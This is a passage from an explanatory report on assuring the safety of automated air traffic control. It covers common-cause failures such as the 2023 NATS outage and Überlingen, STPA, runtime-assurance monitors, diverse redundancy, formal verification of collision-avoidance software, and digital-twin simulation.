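In the middle case, bad data causes only a tenth of the controller's failures but 92% of the collisions. Eliminating every other failure of the controller would reduce the risk by just 8%, so a better conflict-resolution algorithm would do little to reduce the risk until the alert had a separate source of data.

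Engineers look for such links with common-cause analysis. The aircraft guideline ARP4761A divides it into three parts, which would also suit a control centre. Zonal analysis covers failures that could disable everything in one room, such as a loss of cooling. Particular risks analysis covers outside events, such as a fire or a flood. Common mode analysis covers weaknesses shared by parts that are supposed to be independent, including identical software and the same maintenance error repeated on each channel.

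A failure at NATS on 28 August 2023 shows why the third search matters. According to the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the failure began with a valid flight plan from Los Angeles to Paris. The software that prepares flight plans for controllers searched for the point where the aircraft would leave UK airspace. It selected the code DVL and treated it as Deauville in France, although in the airline's plan it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.

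The flight now appeared to leave the UK long before it entered. The primary system treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep errors from reaching controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan and disconnected too. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

The two systems had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, so they would have done well in a zonal analysis, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS had specified that the software must cope with duplicate waypoint names, and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, missed that logic when writing the code. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of circumstances. By the calculation used for failure-free testing, that record supports a failure rate below about one in five million plans at 95% confidence,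 which is impressive but does not rule out the failure that occurred.

The NATS failure adds two entries to the FMEA table: a valid input that shuts down a function and then its backup, and a restart that reloads the cause. The flight plan that triggered the shutdown stayed at the front of a queue, so each time engineers reconnected the systems, the queue sent it again and the software shut down again. NATS told the reviewers that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many, so skipping the plan might not have been safe. Stopping was defensible for a planning system because controllers could work for a while without it. An automated controller that shut down in response to strange data would stop separating the aircraft that depended on it.

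### NASA's analysis of automated separation

The most relevant published studies concern the Advanced Airspace Concept, a NASA proposal for automated separation from the ground. Its main function, the Autoresolver, looks for conflicts three to twenty minutes ahead and sends new routes to aircraft. A simpler backup, TSAFE, handles conflicts less than three minutes away. TCAS and the pilots' lookout remain as further backups. Human controllers still deal with emergencies and special requests, so the concept does not reach EASA's level 3B.

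*Safety analysis for advanced separation concepts* (Andrews, Erzberger and Welch, 2006) used a fault tree to assess the concept. The analysis covered normal conditions, aircraft that leave their expected paths because of information or control faults, and service interruptions. The results suggested that, with suitable safety features, the concept could reach the level of safety expected in 20 to 30 years. Later NASA work adopted several of the paper's values, including a one-in-a-million failure probability for the resolution software and a 30% chance that pilots do not see and avoid the other aircraft, which the collision tree above also uses.

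That later work includes Thipphavong, in *Accelerated Monte Carlo Simulation for Safety Analysis of the Advanced Airspace Concept*, which combined a fault tree with simulation of individual components. Each trial began with two aircraft that would nearly collide if nothing intervened. In every combination that led to a collision, TCAS had failed on at least one aircraft and the pilots had not avoided each other by eye. The combinations differed in what had gone wrong on the ground:

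| Failure on the ground | Collisions per encounter |
|---|---|
| At least one aircraft could not be located | 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Neither function detected the conflict | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| A function detected the conflict, but no solution reached the aircraft | About 6 × 10⁻¹² |

The total was 9.7 × 10⁻⁹, or one collision in about 246 years at the traffic level Thipphavong simulated. Lost surveillance accounted for 93% of it, again because of a shared part: the ground system, TSAFE's data link and TCAS all depend on the aircraft's transponder. When Thipphavong made transponders fail a hundred times as often, the time between collisions fell to 10 years. Similar changes to the cockpit loudspeaker or the device that reads out instructions made little difference. Making conflict detection fail just 20% more often cut the interval from 246 years to 101.

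These studies are good evidence about which parts of such a system matter most, but weaker evidence that it would be safe, because each of the simulation's main assumptions excludes a type of failure that has contributed to real accidents or near misses. The simulation assumes that components fail independently unless the model explicitly links them. It treats an aircraft's position as either available or missing, so an altitude that is wrong but plausible never occurs. It also assumes that once the system finds and delivers a solution, the crew always carries it out correctly and the solution always works.

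### Unsafe instructions from working equipment

Fault trees also become unwieldy as systems grow. Thipphavong notes that the number of failure modes and conditional probabilities grows exponentially with the level of detail. Harkleroad (2013), a review of risk models for the FAA's modernisation programme, cautions that engineers cannot simply expand a fault tree to cover a larger interconnected system. More fundamentally, a fault tree consists of failures, but two aircraft can collide even when every component works as intended.

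Engineers can look for accidents of this kind with Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at MIT. They begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives and carries out instructions and what information comes back. For every instruction, they ask four questions about when it would be unsafe.

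| Question | Example with BAW123 and AEU666 |
|---|---|
| Is it unsafe not to give the instruction? | The system does not stop BAW123's climb below AEU666 |
| Is it unsafe to give it? | The system clears BAW123 to a level that AEU666 is about to enter |
| Is it unsafe too early, too late or in the wrong order? | BAW123 starts to climb before AEU666 has turned |
| Is it unsafe to stop it too soon or continue it too long? | The system lets AEU666 turn back before BAW123 is clear |

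Finally, engineers work out how each unsafe instruction, such as a climb that starts too early, could come about. Suppose the system tells AEU666 to turn behind BAW123 and clears BAW123 to climb at the same moment. It predicts that they will pass 7 miles apart, assuming AEU666 turns within 10 seconds, but AEU666's crew is busy and turns after 40. In the extra 30 seconds, an aircraft at 450 knots flies 3.75 miles further along its old path, which could easily reduce the gap to less than 5 miles. This can happen even though the radar, the software, the data link and both crews have worked normally. Engineers would therefore add a requirement that BAW123 may not climb until the system detects AEU666 turning.

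In *Assuring Safety of NextGen Procedures* (2013), Fleming, Leveson and Placke applied Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a real air traffic procedure and argued that it finds causes of hazards in the design and in the interactions between components. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Review of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) method and results to support NextGen* (2013) considered it as a formal tool for the FAA. STPA does not produce a probability, so an applicant could not meet a numerical target with it alone. Its results also depend on how well the analysts draw the control loops and what they think to ask.

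The collision near Überlingen, Germany, on 1 July 2002 is a strong argument for a failure analysis that covers conflicts between air traffic control and TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system. A Boeing 757 and a Tupolev 154 were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet under the control of the Zurich centre. The controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. Seconds later, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, the Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, and the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

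*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, lists the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent as the immediate causes. As underlying causes, BFU found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss service had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Maintenance that night had also removed the visual conflict alert from the controller's display and interrupted the main telephone lines to neighbouring centres, the kind of common cause that few people would think to include in a fault tree.

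An automated controller doesn't need rest and would probably have detected the conflict at Überlingen minutes earlier. It could still have repeated the fatal part of the accident, in which TCAS and the controller gave opposite instructions, either of which would have worked alone. *A Systems-Theoretic Framework for Safety-Driven Development of System Architectures* (Poh, 2025) uses Überlingen in an STPA of shared collision avoidance for this reason. The accident adds an entry to the table for two systems that give opposite instructions when nothing has failed.

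To prevent this, the automated controller must stop instructing an aircraft as soon as TCAS starts, without waiting for the crew to report it. At Überlingen, TCAS told the Boeing to descend at 21:34:56. The crew reported this to Zurich 23 seconds later, 13 seconds before the collision. The system would need to receive TCAS instructions automatically from the aircraft, and to assume that one might be in force whenever two aircraft came close enough to trigger one.

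### Misheard instructions, crews who do not comply, and attacks

Radio misunderstandings usually come from ordinary mistakes, such as the crew of BAW132 answering a clearance meant for BAW123, or two crews transmitting at once and blocking each other. Human controllers catch many of these by recognising a voice or noticing that a reply came too quickly. An automated controller could compare every readback with the instruction word for word, without lapses in concentration, but its speech recognition could transcribe an incorrect readback as the correct one. Text over data link avoids most of these problems, but replies are slower. With either method, the system should treat the aircraft's movement, rather than the crew's reply, as confirmation.

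Crews also sometimes decline an instruction, often with good reason. The aircraft may be too heavy to climb, or the turn may lead into a thunderstorm. The system must accept "unable" as a normal answer and have another safe instruction ready, which means keeping enough space around each aircraft to use it. The fault tree's value of 2 × 10⁻⁵ would be right if one crew in a thousand did something other than what the system expected and the system corrected 98% of those cases in time.

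A failure analysis should not treat the crew's response as a minor term, because responses to TCAS show how much it can matter. EUROCONTROL's *Collision risk due to TCAS safety issues* (2010) put the collision risk with TCAS version 7.0 at 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, partly because crews sometimes manoeuvred the wrong way. This exceeds the 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ that EUROCONTROL allowed for the entire direct contribution of air traffic management. The figure is historical, since version 7.1 has replaced a confusing command with a simpler one.

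Fault trees are poorly suited to cyberattacks. Many aircraft broadcast their GPS positions through a system called ADS-B, whose messages carry no proof of who sent them, and anyone with a suitable transmitter can speak on an air traffic frequency. An attacker could invent an aircraft, falsify a real one's position or imitate the controller. Random faults can occur at any hour and rarely coincide, but an attacker can choose the busiest hour and corrupt several sources together, so multiplying their separate probabilities is meaningless. The analysis should instead assume that the attack succeeds and determine whether the remaining protections would keep aircraft apart. An attack through a software update would be the hardest to survive, since the update might reach the controller, the alert and the backup on the same night.

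### When control stops

Loss of service needs its own analysis because the fault tree covers a single conflict. During an outage, every conflict in the sector stays unresolved until control returns, and aircraft cannot stop and wait.

The FAA once tried to specify how rarely this may happen, for a system that still had human controllers. It hired IBM in 1988 to build the Advanced Automation System, which was to replace controllers' computers and displays across the United States. The requirement usually quoted is that critical functions be available 99.99999% of the time:

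0.0000001 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3 seconds of outage a year

The arithmetic is correct, but accounts of the project differ. The textbook *Software Architecture in Practice*, by Bass, Clements and Kazman, gives a target of 99.999% for the controllers' workstations, or about five minutes of downtime a year, not counting interruptions of less than ten seconds. The FAA cancelled most of the project in 1994 after long delays and steep cost increases, so nobody found out whether it would have met either figure.

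An average of three seconds of outage a year would also be a poor requirement for a system without controllers. It permits a three-second interruption every year, which is harmless, or a ten-minute outage every 190 years, which could be catastrophic in a busy sector. If every ten-minute outage led to a collision, accidents would be about 190 times as frequent as the limit of one in 320 million hours. The requirement has to limit the length of each outage as well as the yearly total.

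The analysis must then show how the traffic would clear the sector. In a sector 100 nautical miles across, an aircraft at 450 knots leaves within 13 minutes and 20 seconds. If the sector normally contains twenty aircraft, about three enter every two minutes. If the neighbouring sectors need five minutes to stop sending traffic, seven or eight more aircraft will arrive with nobody to control them.

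Most of this traffic should leave safely if the system, like a NATS trainee, has kept aircraft on paths that stay separated. The Autoresolver looks for paths that will stay clear for at least 20 minutes, but its predictions can be wrong if an aircraft climbs more slowly than expected or deviates around a storm. The method works badly near an airport, where arriving aircraft converge on one runway and cannot simply continue straight ahead. They would need published holding patterns at separate levels and enough fuel to fly them. *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* (2008) takes an idea from computing, that a system should lose performance gradually when part of it fails, and applies it to air traffic. Airspace becomes less able to degrade gradually as aircraft fly closer together.

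During its 2023 system failure, NATS reduced traffic gradually. Its controllers had four hours of stored flight data, which staff kept accurate by hand. Manual entry could handle about 60 plans an hour, compared with 800 in a normal busy period. Departure restrictions cut the permitted flow to 360 flights an hour, then 60 and finally 30, but could not affect aircraft already on their way. The failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, but the review found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from it.

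All of this depended on controllers who were at work and had been handling traffic that morning. After some years of autonomous operation, nobody would have recent experience of controlling the sector. It might also be much busier by then, since the Autoresolver's designers have simulated up to three times today's traffic. Keeping a reserve of trained people would be expensive. For flight-plan processing, which is much easier than controlling aircraft, NATS estimated that it would need about 200 extra staff to do 80% of the work by hand, and expected them to make too many errors.

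A provider could limit traffic to what a reserve of practised controllers could take over, but this would lose much of the benefit of automation. Otherwise, another automated system would have to take control, at the same site or in a neighbouring centre. It would need an up-to-date record of every clearance, a working radio link to every aircraft and software that does not fail on the same input as the first system. Engineers would have to repeat the common-cause analysis for the two systems together.

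### Cases nobody planned for

Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing, doubts that any list of failures could be complete enough. In Freethink's *Aerospace engineer explains why AI can’t replace air traffic controllers*, she describes a small aircraft whose instruments cannot confirm that its landing gear is down. The controller has the pilot fly low past the tower, looks at the wheels, reports that they seem to be down and calls fire trucks in case they are not. She argues that technology can perform only the functions its designers planned for, and that controllers contribute most to safety in the worst conditions.

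A designer could answer that the failure analysis now includes this case. Cameras at the runway could photograph the wheels, and a procedure could cover the rest. The designer could also limit the consequences without diagnosing the problem, by having the system treat any doubtful landing gear as failed, clear the runway, alert the fire service and keep other traffic away. Or the system could pass the flight to a person, who would talk to the pilot while the automation kept other aircraft separated.

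These answers work well for the landing gear problem, because it involves one aircraft and allows several minutes to respond. They also weaken Pritchett's claim about planned functions, as does progress in AI since she wrote. A current language model could suggest the low pass without anyone having programmed that response. The difficulty for Level A is showing in advance that the model's suggestions would be safe in cases nobody has described.

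Passing cases to a person is the most practical answer, but whether it works depends on how many arrive at once. Suppose one flight in a thousand needs human help. The sector described above handles about 90 flights an hour, so it would need a person once every 11 hours. One specialist could serve ten such sectors and get roughly one call an hour. But if a storm closed a major airport, dozens of crews in all ten sectors might ask for help within the same few minutes.

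## Can backup systems and mathematical proof reduce what must be tested?

Runtime assurance is a design that allows a complex controller to make occasional mistakes and still be part of a safe system, provided something simpler reliably stops them. The controller, which may contain a trained model or an enormous search program, proposes an instruction, and a simple monitor checks it. If the instruction fails the check, or none arrives in time, a simple fallback acts instead. The monitor, the fallback and the switch between them are small enough for engineers to develop to Level A.

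Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed an early version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. The US Air Force has used a similar system on F-16 fighters since 2014. A computer continuously predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and if the pilot does not react in time, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

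*Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study funded by NASA and the FAA, applied runtime assurance to the automatic landing function of a hypothetical electric aircraft and compared it with a conventional design. The study also mapped the states from which the trusted controller could still reach a safe state within two seconds. The monitor must switch to the trusted controller before the aircraft leaves that region, because afterwards the controller cannot bring it back to safety.

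### How a monitor changes the testing

The sector in the failure analysis handles about 90 flights an hour. Assume, for illustration, that each needs five instructions, that one instruction in 10,000 would create a conflict, and that one in a hundred of these conflicts would end in a collision if nothing else intervened. Without a monitor, the result is:

450 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour

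This is about one collision every three months. To meet the limit of 3.1 × 10⁻⁹ per hour worked out earlier for one hazard, the monitor can miss at most one in 145,000 dangerous instructions. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 435,000 dangerous instructions without a miss, by the formula for failure-free testing.

Testing the whole system for collisions would take about 970 million hours. Testing the monitor is much quicker because testers can give it dangerous instructions directly instead of waiting for the controller to make a mistake, which happens only once in 22 hours. At one instruction a second, they would finish in five days.

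The shortcut works only if the invented mistakes resemble the real ones. A controller may go wrong mainly in unusual traffic that also confuses the monitor, in which case the monitor will miss a larger share of mistakes in service than it did in the test. Testers could use the controller's own mistakes instead, but collecting 435,000 of them would take almost 10 million hours of simulated traffic. That is feasible on a large computer cluster, though the result would then depend on the simulator.

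### Erzberger's Advanced Airspace Concept

The Advanced Airspace Concept, which Heinz Erzberger of NASA proposed in the early 2000s, applies this arrangement to air traffic control. TSAFE backs up the Autoresolver when a conflict is less than three minutes away. It picks a simple turn or change of level that keeps the aircraft apart for a few minutes, without trying to find a good route, and the Autoresolver then works out how to return them to their routes. Erzberger kept TSAFE's task narrow partly so that engineers could verify it more thoroughly than the Autoresolver.

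Three minutes is a sensible limit, as a head-on encounter shows. Two jets at the same level are closing at 15 nautical miles a minute, and TSAFE tells one to climb. The times are illustrative:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Confirm the conflict on two radar updates | 10 seconds |
| Choose an instruction and check it against other traffic | 5 seconds |
| Send it and receive the readback | 15 seconds |
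| Crew starts the climb | 10 seconds |
| Aircraft gains 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute | 40 seconds |
| Total | 80 seconds |

The jets cover 20 miles in that time, so TSAFE must start when they are at least 25 miles apart to keep them 5 miles apart. Starting three minutes before they would lose that separation leaves 100 seconds to spare, enough to repeat an instruction that gets no reply. TCAS acts too late to keep the jets from losing separation, but it can still prevent a collision.

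Looking further ahead would give more time but cause more false alarms, because small errors in speed and climb rate add up to larger errors in position over a longer prediction. False alarms matter more here than on a controller's screen because an automated monitor acts on them by moving an aircraft, perhaps towards another, while a controller can ignore them.

A monitor at AL 1 also has to do a lot by itself, because anything it takes from the main controller can carry the controller's error.

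| What the monitor needs | What could happen if the main controller supplied it |
|---|---|
| Aircraft positions | Both plan around the same wrong altitude |
| A record of clearances | Both expect BAW123 to level off, though nobody told it to |
| Predicted paths | Both miss the same conflict |
| A time limit for each decision | A frozen controller looks like one with nothing to do |
| A link to the crew | The fallback sends a correct instruction that nobody hears |

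The backup system must also be able to silence the main controller, so that a crew never receives instructions from both. It must keep tracking the aircraft after approving an instruction, because a safe clearance can become dangerous if the crew turns the wrong way.

Paielli, Erzberger and colleagues tested TSAFE's detection on recorded cases in which US controllers had let aircraft come too close. TSAFE generally gave more timely warnings than the conflict alert then in use. These tests are useful evidence about detection, but the recordings could not show what would have happened if TSAFE had sent instructions to the crews.

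### A fallback for twenty aircraft

The F-16 needs only one fallback to avoid the ground, because climbing almost always takes it away from the terrain. One fallback may not be enough for air traffic control, because in a busy sector a turn that takes BAW123 away from AEU666 may point it at a third aircraft.

With twenty aircraft, the fallback must keep all 190 pairs apart at once. If each aircraft can turn left, turn right or continue, there are 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. There are only 13 levels from 29,000 to 41,000 feet, where most jets cruise, so the fallback cannot use the simpler method of giving each of the twenty its own level. Sending twenty instructions over a single radio frequency, at ten seconds each, takes 200 seconds. An aircraft at 450 knots flies 25 nautical miles in that time.

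The fallback therefore has to exist before anything goes wrong. One approach is for the monitor to always keep a backup plan that gives every aircraft a safe path until it leaves the sector or reaches a holding pattern. When the main controller proposes an instruction, the monitor tries to build a new backup plan that starts from the situation the instruction would create. If it succeeds, it approves the instruction and stores the new plan. Otherwise, it rejects the instruction and keeps the old plan, which still works.

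Engineers can prove step by step that a sector always has a valid plan to fall back on if it starts with one and every approved change leaves another. The best plans rely on the habit that NATS teaches its trainees and need no further messages.

The argument holds only if neighbouring sectors wait to send in another aircraft until the monitor has found a plan that includes it. A thunderstorm can make part of a plan unusable, so the monitor must keep checking old plans as well as new ones. It must also leave room for uncertain winds and climb rates, which reduces how many aircraft the sector can accept. Near a busy runway, there may be no plan that works without further instructions, so the fallback would have to keep issuing them. That would make it a second, more limited air traffic controller, which would be much harder to develop to AL 1.

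### A network with a table of its own mistakes

Christensen and colleagues tested a different kind of protection, which uses conventional data to correct a neural network's known errors. They call it a Safety Net, but it is unrelated to the conflict alerts that air traffic engineers call safety nets. They applied it to HCAS, which advises turns, and VCAS, which advises climbs and descents. Both are simplified, open-source relatives of the collision avoidance system ACAS X.

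Both systems start from a table that lists the best advice for each combination of distance, angle, speed and so on. The researchers trained small networks to reproduce the table, then ran each network on every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a much smaller table. In operation, the program checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. The combined system therefore gives the original table's answer for every entry.

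| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries checked, in total | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks got right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the table of errors | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Time for one answer on an ordinary processor | 20 microseconds | 46 microseconds |

A purely table-based ACAS X would need at least 4 GiB of memory, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Using a network with a table of its errors takes less memory. It also helps certification because the network's accuracy no longer affects safety, and a poor network only makes the table of errors larger.

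The usual problem of generalisation also disappears, because the network never receives an entry that the developers have not checked. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every entry satisfies several of EASA's learning assurance objectives by construction, including the one that requires a limit on the generalisation error. In the proposed third issue of the guidance, that objective has two parts, a limit predicted in advance and one confirmed afterwards. They expect the complete check to satisfy the second part, but for large networks, statistical theory still gives limits too loose to satisfy the first. EASA has not endorsed their mapping of the check to its objectives.

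Such a net deserves credit only if the right answer is already known for every input and the inputs are few enough to check one by one. The first condition matters because any mistake in the original table passes into the new system. HCAS met the second by fixing both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots. With the full range of speeds and distances, Christensen and colleagues estimate that each part of the turning system would have about 1.2 billion states instead of 53,792.

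The guarantee also covers only the listed values, so the program rounds each real situation to the nearest entry. HCAS lists angles in steps of 9 degrees, so an aircraft 48,000 feet away can be more than 3,700 feet to one side of where the program places it. The original system instead blended the values of neighbouring entries. Damour and colleagues built an earlier safety net in 2021 and used verification tools to check the network over whole regions between entries, but they restricted it to one pair of speeds and one value of the time to closest approach.

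A controller for twenty aircraft meets neither condition. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* reports that EASA, in its third issue, accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of a learned system and aims to keep the uncertainty within limits rather than eliminate it.

The technique could still be useful inside a monitor that examines one pair of aircraft at a time. Checking all 190 pairs at VCAS's speed would take less than a hundredth of a second. But the answers for separate pairs can conflict, such as turning BAW123 left to avoid one aircraft and right to avoid another, so something else would have to combine them.

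### How much credit a regulator might give

A developer would like to assign AL 1 to the monitor and a much lower level to the learned controller it checks. ARP4754A allows something similar for aircraft. If a catastrophic failure requires errors in two independent items, the designer may develop one at Level A and the other as low as Level C.

This is not quite enough for a learned controller on the ground, because Level C corresponds to AL 3, which EASA's 2024 limit excludes. The same division could work on an aircraft.

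The division also depends on where engineers draw the learned component's boundary. EASA allows no lower level for items inside the component, so a monitor there cannot lower the network's level. A monitor outside it might let the designer assign the whole component a lower level from the start. This reading fits EASA's wording, but a developer would need EASA to confirm it before building anything. EASA may also impose independence requirements on the monitor, and it describes the backup as a "traditional" system, so a second neural network would probably not qualify.

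The design that Christensen and colleagues tested is meant to satisfy the objectives in full, so it needs no reduction and avoids this dispute. The 2024 limit would still exclude it at Level A or B.

### Why two channels are worth less than their product

The case for any backup depends on it failing independently of the main system. If two channels each fail once in 10⁴ hours, multiplying the rates suggests that both will fail in the same hour about once in 10⁸ hours, but this assumes that the two programs share no mistakes.

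In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two American universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each version had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

Six of the 27 versions never failed, and on average a version failed on about 700 of the million inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if they failed independently, and eight failed together on each of two inputs.

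By their counts, a randomly chosen pair of versions failed together on about 13 inputs in a million, whereas squaring the average failure rate gives one in two million. When one version failed, the other also failed nearly 2% of the time. If the same were true of the two channels with a failure rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, they would fail together about twice in a million hours, roughly 190 times as often as multiplying their failure rates gives.

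Critics objected that students had written the programs and that a stricter process would have removed many of the shared faults. That may be true of particular faults, but there is a more general reason to expect the pattern. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers who have never met tend to stumble on the same ones. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had expressed this mathematically in 1985. If θ is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input, then for two programs written separately:

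chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. If one hour in a thousand contains a traffic situation that makes one program in ten fail, and no program fails in the other hours, each program still fails once in 10⁴ hours, as before. But both fail in the same hour once in 10⁵ hours, a thousand times as often as multiplying their failure rates would predict.

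In the experiment, three versions voting together still failed only about one-nineteenth as often as a single version. This gain is worthwhile but small compared with the gap between the failure rate of ordinary software and 10⁻⁹.

Designers can reduce joint failures by deliberately making the channels different. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that if two teams must use different methods, inputs that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and the pair can in principle fail together less often than independence predicts. This supports Erzberger's design, in which TSAFE solves a simpler problem than the Autoresolver, and it also supports pairing a learned controller with a conventional monitor. But designers cannot assume this benefit, and testing could not confirm it down to 10⁻⁹.

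### What a proof covers

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program, or a model of one, has a stated property for every input. A proof can cover every distance below 5 miles, whereas a test checks a single distance, such as 4.9 miles. Four badly chosen tests could miss the forgotten brackets in the earlier clearance rule. An attempt to prove that the system never allows a climb on outdated positions would fail, and would usually identify a case where the system allows one.

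DO-333, a supplement to the software standards DO-178C and DO-278A, lets developers use proof to meet some of the objectives they would otherwise meet by testing. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual program units with proofs in Level A software for the A380. Developers still have to run tests on the real computer, because a proof about the source code does not rule out a faulty processor or a wrongly connected sensor.

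The closest precedent for an automated controller is NASA's Small Aircraft Transportation System, a research project of the early 2000s. At small airports without a tower or radar, only one aircraft at a time could normally approach in cloud. NASA designed a procedure that allowed several to approach at once. An automated module on the ground sent each arriving pilot an instruction to follow a specific aircraft or wait, and the pilots kept their own distance from other aircraft.

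César Muñoz, Gilles Dowek and Víctor Carreño modelled the procedure in 2004 as a set of zones, with rules for when an aircraft could move from one to the next. One aim was to show that two aircraft could never wait at the same place and altitude. Their program examined every situation the rules could produce, and they proved that the program was correct. The work uncovered nine problems in the procedure, including one major flaw, and NASA's designers accepted all ten of their recommendations. Finding that flaw before anyone flew the procedure may have been more useful than the final proof.

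The model covered only normal operations, in which pilots follow the rules and the equipment works. It also left out speed and distance, which the researchers added in later models. Those additions bring their own assumptions. Suppose an aircraft begins a 10-mile approach at 90 knots, 6 miles ahead of another, and the proof assumes that nobody flies faster than 120 knots. When the first aircraft lands, the second is still at least 2.7 miles behind. If the second aircraft flies at 150 knots, it catches up before the runway. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't apply to this case because the aircraft exceeded the assumed speed limit.

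In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues proved the conditions under which a vertical instruction from ACAS X is safe, meaning that the aircraft never come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Their model combined continuous flight with separate decisions by the system and the crew. They compared the results with the advice in the real system's tables and found cases in which the advice fell outside the region they had proved safe.

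A simplified calculation shows the kind of condition the proof established. Two aircraft are level at the same height, and one receives an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet a minute. If the crew responds after 5 seconds and pulls up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, the aircraft gains 100 feet in about 10.5 seconds, so an instruction 12 seconds before the closest approach is safe. If the crew takes 8 seconds to respond, the aircraft gains only about 60 feet by then. The proof also assumed that the other aircraft flies straight, and it covered the geometry of the advice, not the complete onboard software.

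In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues used their tool, Reluplex, to check ten properties on a set of 45 neural networks from an early version of ACAS Xu, the variant for drones. One property was that the network never reports "no conflict" when an intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each network had 300 neurons, and each neuron either passes a signal on or outputs zero, so there are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) possible patterns. Reluplex rules out large groups of patterns at once. It proved many of the properties and found inputs that violated others.

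The Reluplex proof covers only a single answer from the network, and a series of individually reasonable answers can still lead two aircraft into a collision. To address this, later researchers combined simplified networks with a model of the aircraft's movement. Reluplex also treats numbers as exact, while an onboard computer rounds them, and in rare cases the rounding can change the answer.

### Testing the assumptions

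A proof reduces testing and changes what remains to be tested. If engineers prove that a monitor keeps aircraft apart whenever crews respond within 30 seconds, testers still need to find out how often crews take longer, but they no longer need to try millions of traffic patterns to check the monitor's logic. By the usual formula, 30,000 responses without a late one would show at 95% confidence that fewer than one in 10,000 is late. A sector that issues 450 instructions an hour produces that many responses in under three days, and air navigation service providers already record them.

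If one response in 10,000 is later than the proof assumes, ten conflicts an hour would produce a case the proof doesn't cover once every 1,000 hours, far more often than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The design must therefore keep aircraft separated even when a response is late, for example by acting early enough to instruct the other aircraft instead. Engineers would have to repeat this reasoning for climb rates, wind, lost messages and wrong altitudes, and then work out which of these assumptions could fail together.

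### Larger networks and proofs written by AI

Verification tools have improved since Reluplex. In recent annual competitions, the best have checked image-recognition networks with more than 100 million weights, but for narrow properties, such as whether a tiny change to one picture alters the answer. For a learned controller, a tool would have to prove a property for every arrangement of traffic in the controller's operational design domain. Christensen and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of tools for collision avoidance networks, in which no tool was both complete (able to settle every case) and fast enough for large problems. It is much more practical to prove the properties of a conventional monitor and leave the network it monitors unproved.

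The effort needed to prove conventional software correct used to be a serious obstacle. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved that seL4, a small operating system core that later flew on an unmanned helicopter, matched its specification. The core had about 8,700 lines of code, and the proof took about 20 person-years, including tool development. A monitor for a whole sector could easily have more code.

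AI systems can now write long proofs, which could considerably reduce the human effort that proof requires. This is an unusually safe use of AI at Level A, because a small conventional program checks every step and rejects any proof that contains an error. EASA's September 2026 paper includes an exemption for tools whose output is fully verified, so the AI might not need its own approval, but the checking program would.

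The checking program, like a coverage measurement, will not reveal a requirement that nobody wrote. If engineers forget to require a larger gap behind a heavy aircraft, the AI may produce a valid proof of the wrong requirement. An AI could also help look for missing requirements, but no proof checker can confirm that the AI has found them all. Controllers and pilots would still have to review the requirements and the underlying traffic model line by line.

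## What can simulation show about an automated controller?

A simulator can test an automated controller on years of traffic without endangering anyone, but the results apply to real airspace only as far as the simulator resembles it. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has published unusually detailed work on this problem. Its researchers have built a digital twin of part of the UK's airspace, a simulation based on recorded traffic and checked against it. They use the twin to train and test experimental controllers, called agents. According to NATS's *Project Bluebird*, agents could in future advise human controllers, a much smaller role than replacing them.

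### A copy of the airspace

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) explains how a digital twin simulates the traffic that London Area Control Centre handles above 19,500 feet, in 32 sectors. The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016, including radar positions about every six seconds, flight plans, controllers' instructions and the agreements between sectors.

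A user chooses a sector for the agent to control, and the twin replays the recorded traffic everywhere else. When BAW123 enters the agent's sector, a flight model replaces its recorded track, and the aircraft turns and climbs as the agent instructs, after a delay for the simulated pilot. The agent faces realistic traffic, but the replayed aircraft can't react to what it does. If the agent hands BAW123 over at the wrong level, nobody in the next sector makes room for it unless the researchers have a person control that sector.

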